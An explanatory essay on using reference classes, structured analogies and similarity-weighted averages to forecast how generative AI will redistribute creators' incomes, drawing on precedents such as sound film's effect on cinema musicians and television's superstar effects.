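# Choosing reference classes when forecasting how generative AI will redistribute creative income

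## What is being forecast and what a reference class is

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music, speech or video in response to a written request. It came into wide use from 2022, and many people have since tried to forecast how it will affect the incomes of creators, meaning anyone who earns money by making creative work, such as performers, writers, illustrators, photographers and translators. Most of these forecasts rely on a precedent. For example, a forecaster might start from what the gramophone did to live musicians, or what Napster did to record sales, and reason from there.

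The forecast is about how income is divided among creators, not how much the industry earns. A streaming company or a publisher can have a good year while most musicians or writers have a bad one, and a rise in creators' combined income can go entirely to a few hundred people. Revenue figures are much easier to find than income figures, so forecasters may be tempted to predict revenue and assume they have also predicted how income will be divided.

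### Catalogue work and commissioned work

Catalogue work is work that a creator makes first and then offers to many buyers, such as a song, a novel or a stock image. Commissioned work is work that a creator makes to order for one client, such as a translation or an advertisement. Many people do both, such as an illustrator who may draw a book cover for a fee and also sell prints online.

Income is distributed much more unequally among musicians than among translators. Sending a song to ten million listeners costs little more than sending it to ten, so almost nothing limits what the most popular musician can earn. A translator can translate only a limited number of words in a day, so the gap between the best-paid translator and the average one is much smaller.

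Generative AI also enters creative markets at different points. In catalogue work, AI-made items are listed alongside everyone else's. By October 2026 the French streaming service Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, and Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reported that such tracks made up about half of uploads. But upload counts are a poor guide to income. 송 (2026), in *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다*, reported roughly 90,000 AI tracks a day but only 1–3% of listening. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, which probably explains part of the gap.

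In commissioned work, generative AI is a tool for doing the job. Of the 573 people who answered ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), 74% used generative AI in their work, and 35% were required to by a client, colleague or employer. The share required to use it had nearly doubled in a year. The risk to income is that clients buy fewer hours or pay less for each.

### Splitting a creator's income into three terms

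For any creator,

income = R × c × s

where R is spending on the market, c is the fraction of that spending that reaches human creators, and s is this creator's share of that fraction. The identity is true by definition, so it predicts nothing. It is useful because it obliges a forecaster to say which term AI will move, and for whom.

Suppose R rises from 100 to 110 after AI arrives, c falls from 0.20 to 0.18, and the share of creators' income going to the top 1% of creators rises from 40% to 50%.

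| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the market (R) | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Fraction reaching human creators (c) | 0.20 | 0.18 | −10% |
| All creators' income (R × c) | 20 | 19.8 | −1% |
| Income of the top 1% | 8 | 9.9 | +24% |
| Income of the other 99% | 12 | 9.9 | −17.5% |

Industry revenue rose by 10%, but creators' total income fell by 1%. The top 1% of creators gained about 24%, while the other 99% lost 17.5%. The arithmetic for the 99% is 1.10 × 0.90 × (0.50 ÷ 0.60) = 0.825. The growth in R and the fall in c almost cancel, so nearly all of the loss comes from the change in s. If this market has 1,000 creators, the average creator in the top ten earned 66 times as much as the average creator outside it before the change, and 99 times as much after it.

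Newcomers also lower s. If the same 19.8 were split among 2,000 creators instead of 1,000, average income would halve even if no star earned more.

These terms are hard to measure. R depends on what the forecaster counts, such as whether music revenue includes concert tickets as well as record sales. Estimates of c also vary widely. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman collected several for the fraction of publishers' revenue that goes to authors. The Society of Authors put it at 3–5% in Britain, the independent publisher Profile Books reported 19% for itself, and the trade journalist Michael Cader relayed an informal figure of about 40% from the largest American houses. These figures cover different firms in different countries, and outsiders can't check the highest one, but they span a roughly tenfold range for a number on which every forecast of authors' income depends. Publishers'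 revenue also excludes the bookseller's cut, so c is even lower as a fraction of what readers spend.

### Top share, median income and the number earning a living

Top share is the fraction of all creators' income that goes to the highest earners, for example the top 1%. Median income is what the middle creator earns when creators are ranked by income. The number earning a living is how many people have creative income above some threshold, such as the minimum wage, though some researchers instead count the people who have no other income. These three measures often don't move together.

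Typical income among British authors fell with no sign that top earners were taking a larger share. *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022) surveyed members of the country's main collecting society for writers and compared the answers with earlier rounds. Among people who spend at least half their working time writing, median self-employed income from writing fell 38% after inflation, from £11,329 in the 2018 survey to £7,000 in the 2022 survey. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 1 (one person earns everything), barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70.

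Over the same years, the share of this group living on writing alone fell from 28% to 19%. It had been 40% in 2006. The median author already earned far less than a living wage in 2018, so this share depends on the incomes of authors well above the median, and its decline doesn't follow from the fall in the median.

The opposite pattern is equally possible. If money moves from comfortable mid-list novelists to a handful of bestsellers, the top share of income rises but the median stays the same, because the median novelist belongs to neither group. Part-time newcomers can also pull the median down even if no existing writer earns less.

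Even measures of inequality can disagree. Thomas and colleagues report that, across all respondents, including occasional writers, total personal income fell in real terms by 60% at the 20th percentile (the level that a fifth of the group falls below) and by 11% at the 80th, which suggests widening inequality. Yet the Gini coefficient for the same incomes fell from 0.69 to 0.59. The likely reason is that a few very high earners strongly affect a Gini coefficient, and a small survey may include or miss them by chance.

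Generative AI did not cause this decline, because the survey closed in April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and its latest incomes came from the tax year 2020/21. The pandemic explains only part of the decline, since median writing income in 2019/20 was already 28% below the earlier level. CREATe, the copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, found a similar decline among visual artists, whose median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500. A forecast that assumes incomes would have stayed flat without AI, and attributes every later fall to it, will overstate AI's effect.

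### What the income data leave out

Official statistics work best for people who have one job and an employer, but creators often have neither. About 78% of Australian artists work freelance or self-employed in their creative practice, according to Creative Australia, the government's arts body. Ireland publishes a monthly count of employees in the cultural and creative industries, which was 36,900 in February 2024. The count comes from payroll records, so it omits the self-employed, including many artists, as an answer in the Irish parliament acknowledged (Oireachtas, 2024).

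Occupation counts can also miss people whose creative work is a second job. Hill Strategies, a Canadian arts research firm, notes that Canada's census records only a person's main occupation, so a painter who spends more of the week in an office counts as an office worker. *Precarity and second job-holding in the creative economy* (Brook, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in Britain, in an average year between 2015 and 2021, about 549,000 people had a main job in a core creative occupation such as acting, writing or photography. Another 113,000 had a second job in one, and some 93,000 of those had a main job outside these occupations. A count of main jobs therefore misses roughly one in seven of the people doing this work for pay. The true share is higher, because the survey covers only jobs held in a single week, so an actor who tends bar in March and performs in June is not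 recorded as having two jobs.

Surveys that seek out the missing people have the opposite problem. SMU DataArts' *Counting the Uncounted* (2025) describes about 22,000 New York artists with a median household income of $20,000, while a federal survey puts the figure for artists' households at about $122,000. Only 17.5% of the New York artists made their living entirely from art. Nearly all of the 22,000 had applied to a guaranteed-income scheme that accepted only people on low incomes, so much of the income gap comes from how the sample was selected. The survey is good evidence that a large group of poor artists exists, but only weak evidence about artists in general.

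Median income can also rise because low earners leave. If five illustrators earn £4,000, £8,000, £12,000, £20,000 and £60,000, the median is £12,000. If the two lowest earners quit, the median rises to £20,000 although nobody earns more than before. Departures are common. Brook and colleagues used a survey that follows the same people over time and found that, of those with a single creative job, 9% were unemployed a year later and 7% had moved to non-creative work. The interviews date from 2011 to 2019, so these figures give the background rate, and any AI effect would be in addition to it.

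Friedman distrusts author surveys for almost the opposite reason, which is that they include hobbyists. An American survey by the Authors Guild had a headline median of $6,080, but many respondents reported little or no income, and the median among full-time authors who earned anything was $20,857. She has a point about hobbyists, but excluding everyone who earned nothing would also exclude novelists whose income has dropped to zero, a loss that forecasters want to count. Her other complaints are harder to answer: respondents choose themselves, many guess at what they earned five years ago, and the surveys average academics and comedians together with novelists. Thomas and colleagues received 2,759 responses from a pool of about 60,000 writers, and they warn that each round of their survey reaches different people. Friedman's remedy is to question the same writers every year and check their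 answers against documents.

Changes in definition can be just as misleading. In 2015 the journalist Steven Johnson argued in the *New York Times* that musicians had fared rather well through the Napster years. His evidence included official figures showing 15% more musicians than in 1999. Createquity, an arts research site, found that changes in how statisticians defined the occupation explained all of that growth "and then some".

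### Reference class, base rate and outside view

A couple plan to redo their kitchen for $20,000, the total of their builder's quote and list of materials. Before trusting that figure, they could ask how other people's renovations went. Fortune (2024) reported that more than three-quarters of American homeowners had gone over budget on their last project, and that 44% of those who overspent did so by at least $5,000. Multiplying the two gives the couple about a one-in-three chance of needing $25,000 or more.

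The other homeowners' renovations are the reference class, the set of past cases whose outcomes are used to predict a new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in that class, here a little over 75% for going over budget. Forecasting from those outcomes before looking at the details of the present case is called the outside view, while working from the quote and the list of materials is the inside view. The couple should start with the base rate and adjust it for what they know about their own kitchen, lowering the estimated risk if they have a fixed-price contract and raising it if the house is a hundred years old.

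In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the distinction between the inside and outside views to a school textbook he worked on in the 1970s. His team expected to finish in about two years. He then asked a colleague how similar projects had gone, and learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and needed eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside-view forecast a fluke. He claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies.

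Homeowners renovate millions of kitchens, but few technologies have disrupted creative incomes, and choosing and weighting them is a problem in itself. Forecasters mostly draw on five precedents, which did not all change the same term of the identity.

- Recorded sound, with talking pictures and television after it, chiefly moved s, because one performance could now reach an audience that had once needed many performers.
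- Radio chiefly moved c, since listeners paid nothing and creators' income came to depend on the licence fees that broadcasters paid.
- Napster, the file-sharing service that took off in 1999, and the streaming services that followed chiefly moved R, first down and then part of the way back.
- Stock photography, the sale of ready-made pictures to many buyers, chiefly moved s, by letting in far more sellers.
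- Machine translation chiefly moved c, because a client who starts from a machine's draft buys less of a translator's time.

Recorded sound and stock photography both involve changes in s, but they lead to different forecasts. When s shifts towards the most popular performers, as in recorded sound, top share rises. When s is spread across more sellers, as in stock photography, average income falls and top share can rise or fall.

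## How to choose past cases and how much weight to give each

Recorded sound and stock photography point to different futures for creators, so a forecaster has to decide how closely generative AI resembles each. A freelance illustrator who draws magazine pictures to order, for example, could belong to at least three reference classes.

- The cinema musicians of 1928 played along to silent films and were about to lose that work to films with sound. They faced a scale effect: a technology lets the most wanted performers serve a larger audience, which raises their income and cuts demand for the rest.
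- The stock photographers of 2006 faced an entry effect: a technology makes work cheaper to produce, so more sellers compete for the same buyers.
- The translators of 2018 faced task automation: a machine does part of a paid commission, so the client buys fewer or cheaper hours.

She has something in common with all of them. If she is like the musicians, she may lose the work altogether. If she is like the photographers, she will sell each picture for less. If she is like the translators, her clients will keep hiring her but pay for less of her time.

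### The reference class problem

An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change depending on which class the forecaster uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help. For example, the class of illustrators in Leeds who draw for gardening magazines and face generative AI may have only one member, and nobody knows yet how AI will affect her income.

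Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects both frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class of cases, and versions of its rivals, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers treat it as a difficulty only for frequentists. But an illustrator who calls her forecast a personal opinion must still decide whether to base it on what happened to musicians or to translators.

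According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. An agency that predicted next year's income for 50,000 illustrators could later check which ways of classifying them had produced the most accurate predictions. Generative AI arrives only once, so nobody can check in the same way whether musicians or translators are the better reference class.

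### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed reference class forecasting in 1979, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned it into a working method for estimating the cost of roads and railways. As Flyvbjerg describes it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), the forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and then places the new project in that distribution.

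To estimate overruns on British road schemes, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects, 80% of which went over budget by no more than 32%. A planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore adds 32% to the estimate, so a £100 million motorway gets a budget of £132 million. If the planner will accept even odds of overspending, the addition falls to 15%.

The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected to spend about £320 million, including a 25% allowance on a base cost of £255 million. The consultants Ove Arup adjusted the same base cost using cost overruns on past rail projects. They estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. They could conclude that the promoters' plan was optimistic without finding a mistake in it.

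In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 studies and found generally positive but mixed results for reference class forecasting. For one set of Turkish public buildings, the method did best before the design stage, but statistical models did better once a detailed design existed. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no pressing reason to adopt the method, because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Another study found that it outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

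Each additional similarity requirement leaves fewer past cases to use. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for real comparison. In the review, one study of 52 projects found that matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects remained.

A forecaster of creative incomes has very few past cases to draw on, and five precedents cannot show how likely a one-in-ten outcome is. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past and that a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and both limits apply to generative AI.

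### Structured analogies

The structured analogies procedure can work with a handful of cases. An administrator writes a short description of the new situation and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar past situations as possible, rates the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as choosing the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy.

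Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile telecoms takeover and a sit-in by artists who wanted state support. They disguised conflicts that experts might have recognised and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Their 2004 working paper of the same title includes a fuller breakdown of the results.

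| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Expert thought of one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert thought of two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

People are likely to remember the 60% figure, but it rests on only 23 forecasts. It is also unclear why experts with several analogies did better. The rule used only the top-rated analogy, so the others could help only by giving the expert a better top choice. Perhaps people who can think of several similar conflicts are better at this task, although experts with more years in conflict management were no more accurate.

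The evidence for using a fixed rule is more direct. In 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time. Applying the rule to the same analogies gave the right answer 45% of the time. An expert on the music business who carefully lists precedents and then goes with a hunch may lose the benefit of listing them.

Forecasters also seem to need real cases rather than imagined ones. In a companion study, *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), Green and Armstrong told novices to assume that 100 similar situations existed and to estimate how many had each possible outcome. This did not make their forecasts more accurate.

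### Similarity-weighted averaging

An income forecast is a number, such as a 20% fall, so a forecaster can average several past outcomes instead of picking one. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) proposed similarity-based forecasting, which gives the most similar cases the most weight in that average.

*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes a test of similarity weighting on film revenues. Ordinary moviegoers read brief summaries of 19 wide-release films, covering the plot, the stars and other main features, and rated how similar each was to earlier films. The researchers then forecast each film's revenue as the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by those ratings. The forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression, and they were particularly good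 at identifying films that would earn little. Nineteen films is a small test, but the method did well even though the raters had no expertise.

Studios tend to use far fewer comparisons. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a studio head who usually forecast a film's revenue from one earlier film and had never used more than two.

Green and Armstrong got a less encouraging result when they pooled all 210 of their experts' analogies. Weighting the analogies by similarity gave 39–40% accuracy, against 46% for using only the closest one. The results probably differ because of the kind of outcome being forecast. Films that earned more and less than the one being forecast can average out to a good estimate, but outcomes such as a strike and a settlement can't be averaged. Income forecasts are more like film revenue forecasts in this respect.

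The formula is

forecast = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where y is the outcome of a past case and w is its weight. The weight should fall as the case differs from the new one on more features. One simple rule is to halve it for every feature that differs. Here are three invented cases for the illustrator:

| Past case | Change in typical income | Features that differ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
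| A | −60% | 4 | 1/16 |
| B | −30% | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | −10% | 1 | 1/2 |

Dividing the sum of the weighted outcomes (−16.25%) by the sum of the weights (0.8125) gives a forecast fall of 20%. A plain average of the three outcomes would have given a fall of 33%.

The data don't show that each difference should halve the weight. If each difference removes a fifth of the weight, the forecast is a 28% fall, and if each removes three-quarters, the forecast is a fall of about 15%. A forecaster should try several such rules and report the range.

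The average also doesn't show how far apart the cases are, and no case in the table ended with a 20% fall. The forecaster can instead divide each weight by the total and treat the result as a probability. This gives the illustrator an 8% chance of an outcome like A, 31% of one like B and 62% of one like C, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to retrain. Whatever the weights, the average will always be between −60% and −10%, so it can't predict a worse collapse or a gain.

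### Features that bear on income

Any two things are alike in some way. The law review article *Analogy expertise and experience* gives the example of a green hat and a green truck, which share a colour and little else. A similarity rating therefore means little until someone has decided which features count. With enough cases, a forecaster can use data to estimate how much each feature should count. *Assessing Box Office Performance* (2014) did this for film scripts, and the resulting similarity method beat both regression and tree-based models. Five precedents are too few for that, so the forecaster has to choose the features by reasoning about what affects income. Five features seem to matter most.

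- Does the technology copy works or make new ones? A performer can ask for a payment on every copy of a recording. An illustrator has no obvious copy to charge for when software makes a new picture.
- Does it cheapen entry? If many more people can produce saleable work, the same spending is split among more sellers.
- Do buyers care who made the work? A fan who wants a new song by a particular singer won't accept a substitute, but a company that needs a picture of a handshake probably will.
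- Is the work commissioned? A client can cut the hours in a commission, whereas someone who makes catalogue work has to compete for an audience.
- Who holds a right to be paid? An illustrator who kept the copyright in her drawings may earn something when a publisher licenses them to an AI company. One who sold it outright probably won't.

The same person can need two forecasts. The illustrator might also sell prints to her online followers. Unlike her magazine work, the prints are not commissioned, and their buyers care who drew them. These are two of the five features, so the past cases get different weights in the forecast for her prints.

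Some features are matters of degree. For example, buyers of children's books may care a good deal who the illustrator is, while buyers of textbooks may hardly care at all. A forecaster can count such a feature as half a difference if she decides to do so before seeing how it changes the forecast.

### Changing the weights when evidence arrives

Once the weights are probabilities, Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change them. The forecaster multiplies each weight by how likely the evidence would be if AI worked like that past case, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

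Suppose a survey finds that magazines have cut their fees for illustrations by a quarter in two years. The forecaster judges that such a cut had an 80% chance of happening if AI works like case A, 50% if like B and 10% if like C.

| Past case | Weight before | Chance of the evidence | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 80% | 22% |
| B | 31% | 50% | 56% |
| C | 62% | 10% | 22% |

The forecast moves from a 20% fall to a 32% fall. Case C began with the most weight but lost most of it, because a large cut in fees would have been surprising if AI worked like Case C.

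Evidence that is equally likely under every case does not change the weights. Reports that illustrators' average income has fallen may be of this kind, since easier entry and task automation would both lower it. Evidence that is more likely under one mechanism than another is more useful. A rising share of income going to top earners would favour the scale effect. A growing number of sellers with falling prices would favour the entry effect, and fewer paid hours on each job would favour task automation.

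The calculation assumes that the past cases are rival explanations and only one is true. In practice, AI may work like stock photography for the illustrator's prints and like machine translation for her commissions, which is another reason to forecast income from prints and commissions separately. The forecaster must also avoid counting the same fact twice, so if she lowered a case's similarity because of the fee survey, she can't apply the survey again through Bayes' rule.

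### Three traps

Someone who already has a conclusion can usually find a precedent to support it. Green and Armstrong suspect that people search for analogies only until they find one that agrees with their forecast. In one of their examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency relied on a comparison with Milford Haven in Wales when it approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, although Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

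Forecasters usually guard against picking cases that suit their expectations by writing down the features and the cases before looking up any outcomes. That is only partly possible here, because anyone who forecasts creative incomes already knows roughly what Napster did to record sales. Someone who expects the opposite result could help by adding cases to the list and scoring the features independently.

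Forecasters can easily count related cases as independent without noticing. Recorded music, radio and streaming look like three precedents, but they share record companies, contracts and much of their copyright law. If musicians fared badly each time because record companies had the stronger bargaining position, the three cases are largely one fact observed three times. When the outcomes of n cases all have correlation r with one another, the cases carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three music precedents are worth about one and a half independent cases. Nobody can measure the correlation from so few cases, but the forecaster can still limit the weight music receives. Suppose there are five precedents, three from music and one from each of two other industries. Equal weights would give music 60% of the total. Giving each industry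 an equal share, and dividing music's share among its three precedents, would give music a third.

Transitions that ended well are also easier to remember, which can distort a forecast. In the case of Kahneman's textbook team, someone who remembered only the comparable projects that were finished would, on Flyvbjerg's figures, have predicted seven to ten years and missed a two-in-five chance of never finishing. In creative work, people who left a trade don't appear in later surveys of its income, and whole trades can be forgotten. A list of precedents made from memory might well omit the wood engravers who cut newspaper illustrations until photographic printing replaced them, although they may be the closest match for illustrators. Technologies that people feared but that changed little are also easy to forget, so they belong on the list too.

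### The dispute over the outside view

Defenders of the outside view think that people are much too quick to call their own case unique. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, argue that decision makers consider the current problem in isolation and neglect the statistics of the past. *Bias Busters* goes further, claiming that a reference class exists even for ground-breaking innovations. Its best example is from 2004, when Kalev Sepp, a former American special-forces officer, wanted to improve the US military's effectiveness in Iraq. In little more than 36 hours, he compiled the strategies and outcomes of 53 earlier counterinsurgency conflicts.

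Sepp's example is a fair challenge to anyone who says that nothing like generative AI has happened before. But a forecaster could probably reach 53 cases only by including the automation of factory and office work, which would make the comparison worse because buyers of that work rarely care who did it and copyright seldom matters.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people use “outside view” for almost any loose comparison. He says the term originally meant reference class forecasting, but people now also apply it to extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts or dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. He complains that the label gives these other methods the good reputation that reference class forecasting earned from data. He doesn't object to reference classes themselves, but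 wants people to name the method they are using.

*The Outside View's Domain* makes a similar complaint through an invented dialogue. Plato argues that life must come from death, just as waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking. When his companion replies that these are different things, Plato accuses him of ignoring research on the outside view. The dialogue mocks people who cite studies of software projects to defend an unrelated analogy.

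One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes giving them up. The reviewer found the distinction useful in practice and wanted people to ask what a speaker meant by it rather than ban it. Kokotajlo agreed that this milder advice was sensible but stood by his own.

Kokotajlo would call an analogy a reference class "with lower standards", with fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that test, the five precedents for creative income are analogies. A forecaster can still use them, but can't claim the accuracy that Flyvbjerg's method achieved with 172 roads. Correcting for past errors may also help less here than in construction. Builders' cost estimates usually err in the same direction, but forecasters of AI's effect on creators include both optimists and alarmists, so they may have no common error to correct.

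Other critics would model causes instead of relying on past cases. Some of the researchers whom Cantarelli and colleagues review object that reference class forecasting corrects a cost estimate without explaining why projects overrun. Courtney and colleagues suggest that a company use a causal model if it can state confidently which conditions lead to which results, and otherwise study similar cases. McDonald's can model a new American restaurant because it has opened so many. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI changes creative incomes, so this test favors studying similar cases.

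Unlike the weighted average, a model can predict an outcome worse or better than any past case. But the forecaster needs numbers to use it, such as how many magazine editors would switch to a machine-made picture at a tenth of the price. For now, many of those numbers would have to come from past cases such as stock photography. The weighted average also relies on reasoning about causes, since the five features are guesses about what affects income.

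Forecasters can combine the two approaches. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Robert Bordley in which a reference class supplied the starting probabilities and a model then adjusted them. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either method alone. But Bordley used simulated decisions, and his result depends on both the reference class and the model being reasonably good.

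## Recorded sound, talking pictures and television: one performance reaches a larger audience

Before recording, a singer could perform in only one hall at a time, so a country with many halls needed many singers. Records removed that limit for musicians, and film and television later removed it for actors and comedians. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why such technologies enrich a few performers and leave many others with less work. His explanation, known as superstar theory, requires that one performance can reach a huge audience at little extra cost, and that a lesser performer is a poor substitute for a better one. Felix Koenig illustrates the second condition in *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (American Economic Association, 2023) by noting that listening to two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than one good show.

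Suppose ten towns each have one singer and 1,000 listeners, and each listener spends £1 a year to hear the local singer. Each singer earns £1,000. Then a record lets anyone hear the best of the ten for 50p, and nine listeners in ten switch to it. The remaining 1,000 listeners still pay £1 each to hear the other nine singers. Ignoring the cost of making records, the best singer now earns £4,500 and the others earn about £111 each. Her share of all singers' income rises from 10% to 82%, although she sings no better than before and may be only slightly better than the runner-up.

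In 1985 another economist, Moshe Adler, argued that stars can arise even among equally talented performers. People enjoy music more when they know something about it, and they learn partly by talking to others who know it too. Someone new to opera therefore benefits from choosing a singer their friends already discuss. One of several equally good singers may get ahead by luck, and each new fan then makes her a better choice for the next listener.

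AI software that sings as well as a star should reduce her income on Rosen's account, because she is no longer hard to replace, but she may keep most of it on Adler's, because listeners want to hear what other people are hearing. An AI-made singer could also become a star if enough people followed it. Both accounts probably hold to some extent in most creative markets, and either is consistent with top earners receiving a large share of income.

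### Cinema musicians after 1927

Silent films had live music. An ordinary American cinema employed between one and seven musicians, and the grandest had orchestras of 50 to 75, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931). Sound films came with recorded music. The number of American theatres with sound equipment rose from 1,300 at the start of 1929 to 13,128 two years later, out of 21,993 in the country.

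The musicians' union took 2% of its employed members' income, so its treasurer knew how many theatre musicians were working. There were 19,780 in 1928–29, 13,860 the next year and fewer than 9,900 the year after. The Bureau put the number displaced at 9,885 in two years, about half the total. Most of them had worked in ordinary cinemas, while the grandest cinemas kept their orchestras for concerts and variety acts.

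The Depression began during those two years, so some of these musicians might have lost their jobs anyway. But about 5,900 of the losses came in the first year, when cinemas were doing well. The film history *The Birth of the Talkies* quotes a Fox executive saying in July 1929 that cinemas were doing 30% more business than in 1928. In August 1931, the Bureau wrote that the slump had only recently begun to affect cinemas seriously.

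The losses of the second year are harder to attribute. As ticket sales fell, managers cut costs by dropping variety acts and the musicians who played for them. The union's figures also cover theatres that staged plays, which were in decline before sound arrived. The number of American theatres where a touring company could perform fell from 1,500 in 1917 to fewer than 500 in 1927.

The count could also be too low, because it starts in 1928–29 and misses anyone cinemas dismissed earlier. In 1929 the union's president, Joseph Weber, estimated that 10,000 musicians were out of work, according to Time's *Weber v. Robots*. He was campaigning against sound films at the time, so he had a reason to choose a high number. Hansard (1931) records that Britain's Minister of Labour told Parliament that 4,478 musicians were unemployed but that she had no information on how far talking films were responsible.

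Washington, D.C. offers a cleaner comparison, because the Depression had probably hurt it less than other cities of its size and all its cinemas had installed sound. They had 193 permanent musicians before a new union agreement in October 1930 and 72 after it, a fall of 63%. Of 101 white musicians who lost their jobs, only 11 had full-time work in music about a year later. Another 19 had part-time work in music, 21 had changed occupation, 20 had left the city and 22 had no job. The other eight had lost touch with the union.

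The jobs didn't come back when the economy began to recover. In the mid-1930s the New York branch of the union picketed theatres and asked managers to rehire orchestras, with "no concrete results", according to Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs. the Talkies*. Sound films therefore probably caused most of the national loss, though the Depression and the decline of the stage must have caused some of it.

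Some people gained from sound film. Songwriters were suddenly in demand, and George and Ira Gershwin accepted $100,000 from Fox for their first sound picture. Projectionists gained too, because a sound projector usually needed two licensed operators, while a silent one had needed a man and a boy. Cinema chains claimed to have added more projectionists than the roughly 10,000 musicians who lost their jobs. That claim looks too high, since the union that included projectionists grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931. In Washington, the number of people in projection rooms hardly changed, but former assistants' pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40.

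The cinema musicians are good evidence for one half of superstar theory, that performers lose work when a recording can replace them, but weak evidence for the other half, that the few who are recorded become rich. *Talkie Victims*, a 1930 newspaper report, counted 400 musicians in the New York and Hollywood studios, whose playing could now be heard in thousands of cinemas. But nobody seems to have documented whether those 400 became rich. Much of the money that cinemas saved on musicians may have gone to studios, equipment makers and cinema owners instead.

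### Film actors

Sound also threatened actors who had become famous without speaking. In *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, Hanssen (2020) studied nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940 and found that careers ended much more often during the transition to sound, among minor actors as well as stars.

The risk of an actor's career ending stayed high after the transition to sound. Careers ended at about 90% of the transition rate in the sound era, compared with 50–70% in the silent era. Unsuitable voices can't explain all of this, because actors who started in sound films had already shown that they could speak on screen. Yet the total number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially, partly because sound made films more popular.

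Some film historians give a more reassuring account. *The Birth of the Talkies* calls it a myth that sound ended most silent stars' careers. Joan Crawford and Gary Cooper, for example, became more popular, although John Gilbert's career never recovered after a preview audience laughed at his first talking film. Both accounts can be true, because the risk of a career ending can rise sharply while most careers continue.

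Judged only by the number of actors in work, sound was good for actors, but it was not good for many of those already working in 1927. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately how many creators will have work after AI and whether today's creators will be among them.

### Local television

Koenig's study of American television is the most direct test of superstar theory. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, starts with a model in which theatres of different sizes each hire one performer. The best performer works in the largest theatre, because talent earns more in front of a bigger audience. The model leads to this equation:

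ln p(w) = γ − [φ ÷ (α + β)] × ln w

Here p(w) is the share of performers who earn more than w. The term α describes how unequal theatres are in size, β describes how unequal performers are in talent, γ reflects the general level of pay, and φ measures how costly it is to serve a larger audience. Television lowers φ, so p(w) falls more slowly as w rises. For example, if φ ÷ (α + β) is 2, performers who earn over $100,000 are one-hundredth as common as those who earn over $10,000. If it drops to 1.5, they are about one-thirtieth as common. Television can also lower γ by making entertainment cheaper, which hurts performers who gain little from the larger audience.

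Koenig derives four predictions for a technology that lowers φ:

- More performers reach extremely high incomes.
- The increase is larger at higher incomes, so the very top pulls away even from other high earners.
- Jobs with middling pay become scarcer.
- Some performers leave the occupation, and total employment falls.

The last two depend on how audiences respond. If people buy much more entertainment when it becomes cheaper, employment can remain steady or grow, as it did for film actors.

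The first American television stations mostly had to film live and close to their antennas, so each new station gave local performers a much larger audience. In 1949 a performer could reach about 62,000 people in an average local market, while theatres had held between 400 and 12,000. Korla Pandit, an organist who played on a Los Angeles station several days a week, was one of the performers who benefited.

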